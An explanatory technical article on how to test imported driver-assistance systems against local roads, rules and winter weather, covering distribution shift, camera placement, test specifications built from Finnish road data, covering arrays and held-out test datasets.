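# Testing imported driver-assistance systems on local roads and in local weather

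## Why a driver-assistance system can fail in a new country

A driver-assistance system steers, accelerates and brakes a car for sustained periods while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. The engineering society SAE International classifies such systems as Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation in its standard J3016. The simpler ones keep a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead on a motorway. Newer ones drive to a destination the driver sets, handling lane choice, junctions and turns on city streets. The best known is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for which Tesla applied for approval in Europe. Companies train these newer systems on recorded driving, much of it from countries where they already sell cars. In another country, the same software has to handle signs, vehicles, habits and weather that barely appear in its training data.

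Driver assistance differs from automated driving in what the person in the driver's seat must do. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving in the conditions it was designed for, so the person may attend to something else, though at Level 3 they must take over after a warning. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rule for what regulators call Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS), a Level 2 system assists the driver but never replaces them, so the driver keeps all responsibility. A car can cross a whole city without the driver touching the wheel and still count as Level 2. The manufacturer also declares system boundaries, the limits within which the system is designed to assist, but the driver must stay ready both inside and outside them.

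### From camera image to steering wheel

For about two decades, most developers built driving software as a chain of separate stages, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. When a car comes up behind a cyclist, for example, perception software uses the camera images to detect the cyclist, the lane edges and a parked van, and to estimate the position and speed of each. Prediction software forecasts the next few seconds, in which the cyclist will probably swing out around the van. Planning software picks a path and a speed that leave room for this, and control software converts the path into steering angle, throttle and brake. Engineers can inspect and replace each stage separately, but the connections between stages are the weak part, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains. A team may tune its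 detector to improve a detection score that has little to do with good driving, and the planner then works from a late and simplified summary of what the cameras recorded.

A single end-to-end network replaces the chain. It receives camera images, the car's own motion and the route, and it outputs either steering and acceleration or a short path for the car to follow. Developers train the whole network together by comparing its output with what a competent human driver did and sending the error back through every layer, so that the inner layers also adapt to driving. In a second phase, they use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve how the network handles the rare and dangerous cases that imitation covers badly. Many current systems keep a recognisable inner structure, such as a map of the surroundings seen from above, but Guan and colleagues still count them as end-to-end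 because developers train that structure towards the final plan.

This change of design affects how engineers adapt an imported system. In a modular stack, a rule about turning on red can be a line of code that an engineer edits for each market. In an end-to-end network, the habits learned from the training country are spread over a huge number of weights, and engineers usually change them by training the network further on other driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez consider it a strength that imitation picks up the unwritten conventions of human drivers, because this makes the car feel natural to ride in, though presumably mainly to people who share those conventions. They also acknowledge that every country requires adaptation to its road geometry, signs, rules and driving culture, and they list early lane choice before turns, particularly in right-hand-drive countries, among the weak points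 of Tesla's system.

### Distribution shift and its kinds

Let x be the input (camera frames, speed, perhaps a map) and y the correct output, which may be a label such as "motorcycle" or the right manoeuvre. The developer's training pairs come from a probability distribution P(x, y), and the pairs the car meets in the new country come from another, Q(x, y). Distribution shift means that P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y). Training makes the average error small under P but does not guarantee a small average error under Q. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, counted half a dozen names for this shift in the machine-learning literature and recommended "dataset shift", a term they trace to the book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*.

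A joint distribution can be factored as P(y | x)P(x) or P(x | y)P(y), and the kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2026) defines each kind in this notation.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the correct response to each input stays the same: P(x) ≠ Q(x) but P(y | x) = Q(y | x). For example, when snow covers the lane markings and leaves a white road with two dark wheel tracks, the right response is to slow down and follow the tracks. That response would have been right in California too, but such roads rarely appeared there. More winter recordings can help up to a point, because training data cannot restore a line that the camera cannot see.

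The class frequencies may change instead, which statisticians call prior probability shift, in which P(y) ≠ Q(y) but P(x | y) = Q(x | y). In an invented example, motorcycles look the same everywhere but make up 2% of vehicles in the training data and 40% in the new city. The detector picks up a blurred shape that is three times as likely to arise from a motorcycle as from anything else. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is a motorcycle is about 6% under the training frequencies and 67% under the local ones. A network that has learned the training frequencies will tend not to identify the shape as a motorcycle, even though it can distinguish motorcycles from other vehicles as well as it did at home.

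In concept shift, the same input calls for a different response: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x), while P(x) = Q(x). Suppose a car is waiting at a red light to turn right and the junction is clear. In most of the United States, the driver may turn after a full stop unless a sign forbids it, but most European countries ban the turn unless a sign or a separate signal allows it. A network trained on American driving can therefore interpret a European scene correctly and still make an illegal turn. Unlabeled video from the new country will not reveal the problem, because the red lights look much alike. Someone has to label the images with the correct local response.

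Whether a case counts as concept shift depends on what the input x contains. If x includes the country, "red light in Ohio" and "red light in Belgium" are different inputs, each with one stable answer. The network then needs examples of the second, which is an easier problem. The definitions also depend on causation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "covariate shift" only for tasks where x determines y, as a traffic scene determines the right manoeuvre, and "prior probability shift" only for tasks where y produces x, as a motorcycle produces the pixels that show it. A driving system includes both kinds of task.

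Moving a system to a new country can bring several of these kinds of change at once. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a study of LiDAR (laser-ranging) detectors, not of driver-assistance products, reports that even the class "car" covers different vehicles in the two countries. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup about five metres long, while Germany's was a compact of about four. The study's German dataset was also recorded around one city, Karlsruhe, in daylight and clear weather, so geography and weather changed together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors change at once because they considered them impossible to solve at the time. An importer therefore cannot predict from theory alone how the system will perform. Local recordings labelled with the correct local answers are more useful, because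 the importer can use them to measure performance directly without assuming which factor changed.

### The same model behind another camera

A system can also fail on a familiar road if its cameras are mounted differently than they were in training. This is called sensor shift, and it affects imported systems whenever a supplier fits one driving model to several makes of car. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a change from P(x | C_train) to P(x | C_test), where C is the lens properties, positions and angles of all cameras. The paper evaluates research planners on synthetic images of the same scenes from displaced cameras. The table gives the average distance, in metres, between the planned path and the human driver's path.

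| Planner | Original cameras | Cameras 1 m higher | Cameras shifted 1 m lengthwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 1.46 | 1.57 |
| World4Drive | 0.48 | 1.06 | 7.10 |
| VR-Drive (trained on varied viewpoints) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| AD-MLP (uses no camera images) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.81% with the higher cameras. VR-Drive's small losses suggest that developers can train away much of this sensitivity if they foresee the change. AD-MLP, in the last row, has the lowest error of all, but it plans from the car's own motion alone, so displaced cameras cannot affect it. Closeness to a recorded path is therefore weak evidence that a system has perceived the road. The rise within each row still reflects the effect of the cameras, because nothing else changed. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026)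 rendered identical simulated scenes through different camera arrangements and found that geometry alone shifted performance substantially, by an amount that depended on the network's design.

Mounting a camera higher makes the same patch of ground appear further below the horizon in the image. If a network has learned to associate each row of the image with a certain distance, it will now misjudge distances, even when the developer supplies the new camera's exact position. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, found such a row-by-row pattern in a publicly released detector. On a real car with five correctly calibrated cameras, the detector's mean average precision for vehicles (a score from 0 to 1) was 0.041. The score rose to 0.420 after they re-rendered the images to resemble those from the original cameras and corrected the detector's built-in assumptions about position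 and frame rate, without retraining it. Most of the apparent failure to detect vehicles therefore came from a mismatch between the model and the camera setup, though a score of 0.420 is still far too low for anyone to rely on the detector.

### What an average hides

A slice is the part of a test set that shares a condition, such as night driving on snow. If a score averages over frames, the total is Σ w(s)·m(s), where m(s) is the score on slice s and w(s) is that slice's share of the frames. A system can therefore perform terribly on a rare slice with little effect on its total score.

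*RoboBEV* (2023), a robustness test for camera-based perception, reports that one model scored 0.495 on clean images, 0.285 in simulated fog and 0.099 in simulated snow, on a composite detection score from 0 to 1. If 2% of the test frames show snow and the rest are clean, the weighted sum is about 0.487, and hardly anyone would notice the loss. With 20% snow, it falls to about 0.416. (These sums are approximate because the composite does not average exactly over frames.) Only exposure, the share of driving that takes place under a given condition, differs between the two cases, and it is one of the things that change when a system moves to a new country. Even the lower sum hides the 0.099 score in snow, which is the score that matters to someone on a snowy road.

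A system can also perform poorly in conditions unrelated to weather, such as at longer distances. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested a LiDAR detector on the same dataset, nuScenes, it averaged 40.2 out of 100 for cars up to 70 metres away, including partly hidden ones. It scored 73.2 for cars within 30 metres, but only 17.1 for those between 30 and 50 metres away. At 50 km/h, a vehicle would reach a stationary car 30 metres ahead in just over two seconds.

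A planner's average score can rise while its driving gets worse. When Zhu and colleagues adapted a released planner with a conventional method, its score on complete predicted paths rose from 0.698 to 0.809. But in simulation, where the planner's decisions affected the situations it faced next, successful runs fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and collisions rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. A car executes only the first part of each plan before it plans again, so a small speed error at the start of the path, which had little effect on the score, recurred at every step.

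### The driver as part of the system

All these results concern the software alone. When a driver is supervising, harm occurs only if the system makes an error and the driver does not correct it in time. If the system makes e dangerous errors per kilometre and the driver misses a share m of them, the rate of harmful events is roughly e × m. A local test that measures only e therefore cannot estimate this rate.

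The two factors are linked. UNECE warns that the better a system works, the more its driver is likely to trust it and the less closely they will supervise it. If a system makes one dangerous error every 100 km and the driver misses one in a thousand, there is one harmful event per 100,000 km. If an update cuts errors to one per 1,000 km but the driver relaxes and misses one in fifty, harmful events double to one per 50,000 km. These numbers are also invented, and real drivers may not relax this much, but the example shows why a lower error rate alone is not enough evidence of safety.

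Both factors can get worse in a new country. Snow that hides the lane from the camera also hides it from the driver, and it lengthens the stopping distance. A driver who has learned over months where the system is reliable may be slow to react to an unfamiliar kind of error. But a local driver knows that the turn on red is illegal and may have a foot on the brake before the car moves. UNECE accepts that a system may not fully comply with the varied traffic rules of different countries, and relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate. How well this works depends on people's reaction times and attention, which a score for the network doesn't measure.

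### Who checks before sale

The legal regime determines whether anyone tests the combination of system, driver and local road before sale. Under type approval, an authority or a technical service it designates first examines the vehicle type, and the manufacturer may sell it only after receiving a certificate. For a DCAS, the manufacturer submits documents and a representative vehicle to the approval authority of a country that belongs to the 1958 Agreement, the treaty behind the UN vehicle regulations. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer itself declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can test them afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls, but it issues no certificate before sale. Under mutual recognition, countries that apply the same UN regulation accept one another's approvals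 under it. This spares manufacturers dozens of repeated tests, with little loss of safety for headlamps or seat belts, since a seat belt works the same way in Lisbon and in Tromsø. But a driver-assistance system's performance depends on snow, signs and the local mix of traffic, and approval in a flat country with mild winters can allow its sale in a mountainous one with long winters, even if nobody has driven the system there.

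## Turning local roads and weather into a test specification

A test specification lists the conditions in which testers will run a system, the values each condition can take and the number of runs at each value. "Drive it in Finland in winter" is too vague, because two teams could follow it and drive on different kinds of road. A specification therefore describes the region in a standard vocabulary and takes its values from local records. The vocabularies come from automated driving, where engineers call the conditions in which a system should work its operational design domain. The nearest counterpart for driver assistance is the system boundaries that a manufacturer declares under UN Regulation No. 171.

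### The standard vocabularies

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) distinguishes the operational design domain from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions where people will use the system. An imported system comes with a design domain, and the region determines the target domain, so local tests should concentrate on the differences between the two. ISO expects any real region to contain conditions outside the design domain. It recommends testing inside the design domain, at its edge and outside it, and requires testers to compare the finished test set with the domain definition to analyse how much of the domain the tests cover.

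The standard grew out of a British specification, PAS 1883, whose technical author was Khastgir. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) divides driving conditions into scenery (whatever is fixed in place), environmental conditions and dynamic elements (whatever moves). The table regroups these categories by subject.

| Subject | What the 2020 taxonomy contains | What a local author must add |
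|---|---|---|
| Road layout | Road type, curve radius, gradient, number and width of lanes, side of travel, junction type | How common each layout is |
| Surface | Material, damage, and conditions such as ice, snow, standing water or leaves | How slippery the ice is |
| Markings and signs | Lane and edge markings; information, regulatory and warning signs; fixed or variable | What each sign and line requires |
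| Traffic | Density, volume, flow, special vehicles, vulnerable road users, animals | Which vehicles and species, and how they move |
| Weather | Rain in mm/h, wind in m/s, snowfall by visibility, fog, dust, smoke | How often each band occurs |
| Light | Day (above 2,000 lux), night (below 1 lux), the range between, sun position, street lighting | How much traffic drives in each |
| Connectivity | Links to other vehicles and to infrastructure, satellite positioning | Where the signal fails |

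The snow bands are less objective than they look because they depend on a human observer's judgment of visibility. Light snow means visibility above 1 km, and heavy snow means visibility below 0.5 km. These bands suit cameras fairly well, but Khastgir warns that visibility applies directly only to sensors that work at visible wavelengths.

BSI, the British standards body, withdrew the 2020 edition of PAS 1883 in March 2025. Its replacement, *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is a guide to applying ISO 34503. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes another taxonomy, which merges several earlier schemes into six categories, including digital infrastructure and the vehicle's own capabilities.

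ISO and BSI wrote mainly for Levels 3 and 4, though Khastgir notes that the 2020 taxonomy may also be relevant to Levels 1 and 2. The taxonomy leaves the human driver out of the domain, and this omission matters more for a system that depends on a driver. The teleoperation paper also describes an "operational envelope" for ships that includes what the human operators can do, which seems a better model for driver assistance.

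### Where the local values come from

Exposure to a condition is the share of driving done in it, which can differ a lot from the share of time it is present. Suppose ice covers a road for eight hours each night, and 12% of the day's vehicles pass during those hours. The ice is present a third of the time, but exposure to it is 12%. An analyst therefore needs hourly traffic counts as well as hourly weather data for the same stretch of road.

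In *The Palm distribution of traffic conditions and its application to accident risk*, Finnish researchers present a general method for comparing the conditions that drivers in accidents met with those that an arbitrary driver meets. Malin, Norros and Innamaa (2017) applied it to Finland's main roads for 2014–2016 in *Onnettomuusriskit eri keleillä Suomessa* ("Accident risks in different road conditions in Finland"). They matched estimated hourly traffic, weather and surface data for each road section with 235 fatal accidents, 2,688 injury accidents and 13,869 accidents with property damage. A condition's relative risk is its share of accidents divided by its share of driving, so 1 is average. In the northern inland zone, the risk was 3.1 on icy, very slippery roads and 0.8 on dry ones.

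Every source of road-condition data has gaps. Malmivuo and Kärki (2002), in *Ajokeliin liittyvä riski* ("Risk related to road conditions"), note that weather stations observe around the clock but classify the road surface less reliably than people do, while human observers cost too much to keep on the road continuously. Both observe single points, so the analyst has to generalise to long stretches. According to the Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Road weather conditions for drivers*, the institute's winter service describes the main roads, and conditions on smaller ones may be quite different. A specification for rural driving therefore needs observations from minor roads.

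Crash records supply the accident share, and the better ones also show which circumstances occurred together. Traficom's *Liikenneympäristön riskit pääteiden henkilövahinko-onnettomuuksissa* (2019), a study of road-environment risks, uses investigators' files on 458 fatal accidents and data on 5,739 injury accidents, all on Finnish main roads in 2013–2017. But these records cover human failures, and an imported system may fail in places where people rarely do. Crash records can't show those failures before the system arrives.

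### Exposure and severity

Each condition needs to be weighted by its exposure and by its severity, meaning the harm that a failure there would probably cause. The expected harm on a typical drive is H = Σ p(s)·q(s)·c(s), where p(s) is the exposure of condition s, q(s) is the chance that the system and its driver fail in it, and c(s) is the harm per failure. Tests measure q, and the specification has to supply p and c from local records.

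Relative crash risk is only a rough stand-in for c, because it combines how often people fail with how bad the consequences are. The estimates also disagree. Malmivuo and Kärki put the risk of an injury accident on icy coastal main roads in Finland at 30 to 50 times the risk on dry, bare ones, but they cite a Swedish calculation of only 8 times for a similar share of icy driving. The figures of Malin and colleagues for the northern inland zone imply about 4 times (3.1 divided by 0.8). Different definitions of "icy" probably explain part of this, and errors in exposure may too, because halving the estimated exposure doubles the calculated risk. Multiplying exposure by relative risk gives the condition's share of accidents, which these errors don't change, so that share is safer to use for dividing up a test budget.

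A bigger difficulty is that people get used to winter. *Wintertime road conditions and accident risks in passenger car traffic* (Pöllänen, 2010) reports that the rarer a winter road condition is, the more dangerous it is. On Finland's connecting roads, which are the minor roads in the data, fatal accidents per kilometre were a third as frequent on snow or ice as on bare road. Presumably local drivers slow down and have had years of practice. A system trained in California lacks that practice, so severity weights based on these accident rates would cut back the tests it most needs. It would be wiser to give no winter surface a lower severity weight than bare road.

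Rare conditions need more test runs than random driving would provide. Thin ice accounts for 4% of the observations on connecting roads, so 1,000 random runs on those roads would include only about 40 on thin ice. If the system failed in 10% of those 40, the standard error of the failure rate would be nearly 5 percentage points. With 250 deliberate runs on thin ice, it would be below 2. This oversampling does not distort the overall average if the testers weight each condition's result by how often that condition occurs.

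The textbook formula for the most precise estimate of H makes the number of runs in each slice proportional to p(s)·c(s)·√(q(s)(1 − q(s))), using a guess for q before testing starts. But this can leave a rare slice, such as thin ice, with only a handful of runs, and an authority will want to know how the system performs in that slice specifically. The specification should therefore also set a minimum number of runs for every slice.

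### Sixteen tests instead of 1,024

Conditions also interact. Khastgir gives the example of a system limited to 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain, and warns that a plain checklist may miss such dependencies. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical because five factors with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, before any repeats.

Software testers use covering arrays to shorten the list. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) defines a t-way covering array as a minimal list of tests that contains every combination of values for any t factors. With t = 2, the list covers all pairs. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so the list must cover 160 value pairs. Each test covers ten of them, so the list needs at least 16 tests, and 16 are enough if no value pair appears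 twice.

To build such a list for this case, a tester can write the values of one factor down the side of a four-by-four grid and those of another along the top. The tester then fills the cells with the values of the other three factors so that each value appears once in every row and column, and any two of these three factors also meet in all 16 combinations. Mathematicians call this a set of mutually orthogonal Latin squares. Such a grid does not exist for every number of factors and values. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that finding the smallest list that covers every pair is NP-hard, so in practice testers settle for a good one. In *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (2019), a software tool covers the pairs among four initial car speeds, three car positions and four pedestrian speeds in 16 tests, instead of the 48 needed to test every combination.

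*ComOpT* (2021) applied the method in simulation to Baidu's Apollo and found situations in which the car hit crossing pedestrians or could not complete a trivial right turn. The ComOpT tool also accepts constraints to avoid testing impossible combinations. Apollo is automated-driving software, not a driver-assistance system.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three or more particular values at once. The 16 tests include 160 of the five factors' 640 value triples, or a quarter. Covering all of them takes at least 64 tests. If a failure needs four particular values, a 16-test list has a one in sixteen chance of including that combination.

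Winter roads produce such combinations. Malmivuo and Kärki cite a 1983 Finnish study in which the accident rate was highest on untreated ice, in rain, on an unlit road after dark, at 56 times the rate on a dry, bare road in daylight. The exact multiple deserves little trust because few accidents can have happened in so narrow a category, but the pattern is plausible. *Requirements-driven Test Generation* notes that testers typically supplement covering arrays with random sampling because of such combinations. A combination that local people already know to be dangerous can go into the specification by hand.

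### Local objects: the kangaroo problem

A covering array contains only the values that somebody thought to list. Volvo developed its animal-detection software around moose and other large animals in Sweden, and in 2017 the Australian press reported that it miscalculated the distance to kangaroos. The software used the ground as its reference for distance, so a kangaroo in mid-hop seemed farther away than it was, then seemed to come closer when it landed.

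The geometry is simple. Suppose the camera sits 1.4 m above a flat road, and a kangaroo 30 m away has its feet 0.7 m off the ground. The line of sight past its feet meets the road 60 m from the car. Software that assumes feet on the ground would place the animal at twice its true distance, and a moment later it would be back at 30 m. (These measurements are invented, but any jump produces the same kind of error.)

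Photographs of grazing kangaroos would not have revealed this fault, which appears only when the animal jumps. In ISO's terms, the animal is part of the operating conditions and its behaviour is part of the scenario, and a specification needs both. The standards published since then meet this need only in part. The 2020 taxonomy counts animals among the traffic agents but names no species or gaits, so a manufacturer could satisfy the entry by testing with a dummy moose. The 2025 guide adds categories for motor vehicles and vulnerable road users, according to its scope statement, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*. Local authorities still have to name the animal, as Nordic regulators did when they raised moose and ice as concerns about Tesla's system.

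When a driver-assistance system developed in Sweden encounters kangaroos in Australia, the problem is covariate shift, because the animals are unfamiliar but the right response to a large animal on the road is the same in both countries. Local recordings can therefore expose the system's failure to handle kangaroos and help to correct it.

### Local rules

Traffic rules need a separate list because the same scene can require different responses in different countries (concept shift), and more video will not show which response is correct. In Finland, as in much of continental Europe, a driver at an unmarked junction must give way to traffic from the right, but recordings of such junctions show only what people usually do there.

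The specification should therefore start from the traffic law and the official sign catalogue. For each rule, it should describe a scene where the rule applies and give the correct response, checked by a local expert. Each scene also needs a close variant with a different correct response, such as the same junction with the give-way sign on the other road. Otherwise a system that always stops would pass. Choosing scenes by how often drivers meet them makes little sense here, because a system that has learned the wrong rule will probably break it nearly every time. Every rule needs its own tests, but a few per rule will reveal such an error.

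A sign catalogue also helps identify which objects to test. Finnish warning signs have a yellow background, while most European ones are white, and a detector may fail to recognise them because of the colour even though the meaning is the same. Standard taxonomies are less useful for specifying meaning, since the category "regulatory sign" does not include what the sign requires. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) adds a country code to the ISO scheme and treats road signs as country-specific.

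### A sample specification: minor roads in Finland, December to March

The specification below covers the four winter surfaces on connecting roads. Bare road, with an exposure of 18%, is the baseline and has its own runs.

| Factor | Values | Exposure | Risk for human drivers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Thin ice; bare ruts; snow or ice; loose snow or slush | 4%; 12%; 62%; 5% | 1.3; 0.7; 0.5; 0.8 (bare Class I main road = 1; bare connecting road = 1.5) | Pöllänen |
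| Light | Daylight; twilight; dark with street lights; dark without | To calculate from hourly traffic counts and sunrise times | 97; 222; 189; 146 accidents per 100 million km | Malmivuo and Kärki, citing data from 1974–77 |
| Snowfall | None; light; moderate; heavy | To calculate from weather stations and traffic counts | 0.8–1.0; 2.1; 2.1; 3.1 (average = 1) | Malin and colleagues, northern inland main roads |
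| Encounter | Oncoming lorry; pedestrian; moose; stopped car | To estimate from traffic counts and local observation | To calculate from crash records | National accident data |
| Layout | Straight; bend; crest; unmarked junction | To calculate from road maps and traffic counts | To calculate from crash records | National road and accident data |

The risk figures use different baselines, so they are comparable only within a row. The categories in the snowfall row match only approximately, because Malin and colleagues classify snow by weather symbol and the standard bands are based on visibility. Pöllänen's exposures are shares of visual observations across the whole country, not weighted by the traffic at each observation point.

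These are the 16 pairwise tests. Each cell gives the snowfall, the encounter and the layout.

| Surface | Daylight | Twilight | Dark, lit | Dark, unlit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin ice | None, lorry, straight | Light, moose, junction | Moderate, stopped car, bend | Heavy, pedestrian, crest |
| Bare ruts | Light, pedestrian, bend | None, stopped car, crest | Heavy, moose, straight | Moderate, lorry, junction |
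| Snow or ice | Moderate, moose, crest | Heavy, lorry, bend | None, pedestrian, junction | Light, stopped car, straight |
| Loose snow or slush | Heavy, stopped car, junction | Moderate, pedestrian, straight | Light, lorry, crest | None, moose, bend |

Pairwise coverage leaves out some combinations. The grid has only one test with a moose in unlit darkness, and it is on loose snow rather than a fully snow-covered road, although snow or ice is by far the most common surface here. The author should add the missing moose test by hand, along with rain on untreated ice in the dark. The top right cell combines heavy snowfall with thin ice, which the snow would soon bury. If the author rules this combination out, deleting the test would also leave nine other value pairs untested. Two tests can replace it, one with a different surface and one with lighter snow, bringing the total to 17.

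Each surface gets a quarter of the 16 tests, so thin ice is heavily oversampled and the results need weighting. If the system fails in 10% of runs on thin ice, 2% on bare ruts, 3% on snow or ice and 6% on loose snow, the plain average is 5.25%, but the average weighted by exposure is 3.4%. Weighting the individual cells would require joint exposures from hourly records. Loose snow and heavy snowfall tend to occur together, so multiplying their separate shares would underestimate how often they coincide.

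The rules go on a separate sheet, with the Finnish Road Traffic Act and the sign catalogue as sources. The sheet would include, for example, the rule that drivers give way to traffic from the right at unmarked junctions, and the general limit of 80 km/h outside built-up areas unless a sign sets a different limit.

The exposures will soon be out of date. Pöllänen's surface data come from three winters between 2003 and 2007, one of them very mild, and he found large differences between winters and between regions. The Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Future slippery season shorter but more dangerous due to climate change* (2022) reports that icy winter roads become more common in northern Finland by 2041–2060 in simulations of a strong warming scenario. Each exposure therefore needs a date and a range across several winters, and an authority should recalculate the exposures before reusing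 the specification.

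## Building held-out test sets from local data

A held-out test set contains recordings of the conditions in the specification, together with the correct answers. Engineers use it only to measure a system, never to train or tune it, because a system adjusted on the same recordings may score higher on them than it would on new ones. Most public driving datasets come from research on automated driving, and each tests one component, such as a detector or a motion predictor. They show how to build a test set, but none of the results below comes from a driver-assistance product on sale.

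### Choosing slices and collecting drives

Each condition that needs its own score becomes a slice of the test set. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses a small dataset that pairs each of four kinds of route (campus, motorway, residential and rural) with each of six conditions (fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light). One extra slice, the campus in good light, brings the total to 25. If the team had recorded snow only on rural roads, nobody could tell whether a low score in snow came from the snow or from the roads.

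Existing recordings will rarely fill every slice. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, reports that several widely used datasets include night and rain, but fewer include fog, snow, glare or reflections from wet roads. Flooded roads were almost entirely missing from datasets until *FRED* (2026), which is devoted to them, even though automated vehicles had reportedly failed to cope with flood water several times.

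The next step is to record drives, and the number of separate days matters as much as the number of frames. *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (CADC; Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) describes 75 drives in the region of Waterloo, Ontario, recorded with eight cameras and a lidar. Snow covered the road in 57 of them. The dataset has 7,000 labelled frames but was released without baseline detection scores. The team recorded all the drives on three days, so a single day's light and type of snow may affect a large share of the frames. A local tester with the same budget would do better to spread the drives over many days and at least two winters.

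A weather label alone can also mislead. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five lidar detectors trained on KITTI, a clear-weather German dataset, on 30,104 labelled cars recorded in snow in northern Michigan. The detectors scored better as snowfall increased. Filtering the falling snow out of the scans raised their scores by 6.72% on average, but the upward trend remained, so falling snow did hurt detection but something else outweighed it. The number of lidar points on a car, along with its distance, predicted detection far better than snowfall did, and cars in heavy snow returned more points. Yang and Bos suspect that settled snow makes cars larger and less shiny, but they have not tested this. A tester who compared only "light snow" with "heavy snow" would have concluded that snow helps. Each labelled object therefore needs a recorded distance and apparent size, so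 that testers can compare similar objects across slices.

### Three designs and what they isolate

| Design | What the tester does | What it can isolate | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out a place | Tests in cities absent from the training data, in familiar weather | The effect of an unfamiliar place | Whether roads, vehicles or habits caused the loss |
| Hold out a condition | Tests in snow, for example, on routes also recorded in clear weather | The effect of weather or light | Whether traffic changed along with the weather |
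| Add artificial weather | Computes fog, rain or snow into clear images | The change in the image, with every object in the same position | Whether real weather has the same effect |

The best-known dataset that tests models on places left out of their training is *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), built partly from 600,000 scenes recorded by Yandex's automated cars. A model receives a map and five seconds of the surrounding traffic's movement, and predicts the next five seconds. The training scenes were recorded in Moscow when there was no rain or snow, and the final test scenes come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan. The usual metric lets the model propose up to five paths for a vehicle and measures the average distance between the closest one and the true path. For a simple baseline model, this error rose 31%, from 0.829 metres on unseen Moscow scenes to 1.084 metres in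 the new cities.

The new-city scenes also include rain and snow, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of place from that of precipitation, though Malinin and colleagues provide tools for dividing the data differently. They also set aside a second group of unfamiliar places, two in Russia and one in Israel, for use during development. The same baseline's error rose by only 17% there, so a team using that figure to predict the loss in the final cities would have expected little more than half the actual loss. The models' uncertainty scores barely distinguished familiar from shifted scenes, reaching at most 52.8% on an accuracy measure where 50% is guessing. Researchers still use Shifts to look for better warning signals, as in *Forecasting the Past* (2026).

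The India Driving Dataset can serve as a held-out test set for Indian traffic. In *IDD*, Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) labelled 10,004 images from 182 drives on Indian roads and found that leading models scored much lower on them than on Cityscapes, a standard set of clear-weather street images recorded mainly in Germany. Unfamiliar vehicles, looser lane discipline and rougher road edges all contribute to the gap, so it indicates that a model needs Indian data but not which kind. In *IDD-3D*, Dokania, Abdul Hafez and colleagues (2022) later added 12,000 labelled lidar frames for detecting and tracking objects in three dimensions.

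To separate place from weather, a tester needs four slices: home and local roads, each in clear weather and in snow. Suppose a detector finds 92% of pedestrians on clear home roads, 84% on snowy home roads and 86% on clear local roads. If the two losses simply added up, it would find 78% on snowy local roads. If it finds only 66%, the other 12 points come from the combination, and neither a clear-weather test abroad nor a winter test at home would have revealed them. (These figures are invented.)

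The Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (*ACDC*) comes closest to holding out only a condition. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove Swiss roads in fog, rain, snow or darkness, then drove the same routes in clear daylight. They used satellite positions to match each of 4,006 adverse-condition images with a clear-daylight image from nearly the same viewpoint. The dataset tests semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person. The score is mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of pixels that both the model and the label assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it, and the results are averaged over 19 classes.

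HRNet, a strong model at the time, scored 80.4 on Cityscapes, but the Cityscapes-trained version scored 35.3 on ACDC, with 44.8 in rain, 38.4 in fog, 35.1 in snow and 20.6 at night. Weather and darkness explain only part of the drop, because the ACDC images also come from different towns and a different camera. Even within ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the camera in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather but behind it in fog, rain and snow. A local tester can measure the effect of conditions more accurately by keeping the camera in one position, labelling images of the same places in good and bad conditions, and subtracting one score from the other. The team also kept only recordings with intense bad weather, so an ACDC score doesn't show average performance over a real winter.

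Repeated routes are also useful for testing how well a car tracks its own position. In *Boreas Road Trip*, Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026) recorded nine routes several times each, 643 km in total, and found that many leading methods worked well in simple surroundings but much worse on these roads.

A developer can extend the design by varying the share of training data that shows the condition being tested. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained each version of a detector on 40,000 images, between none and half of which showed night scenes, and tested every version on night images only. Developers can use this design to estimate how much local data an adaptation needs. But it requires retraining, so only someone with access to the model's code and data can use it.

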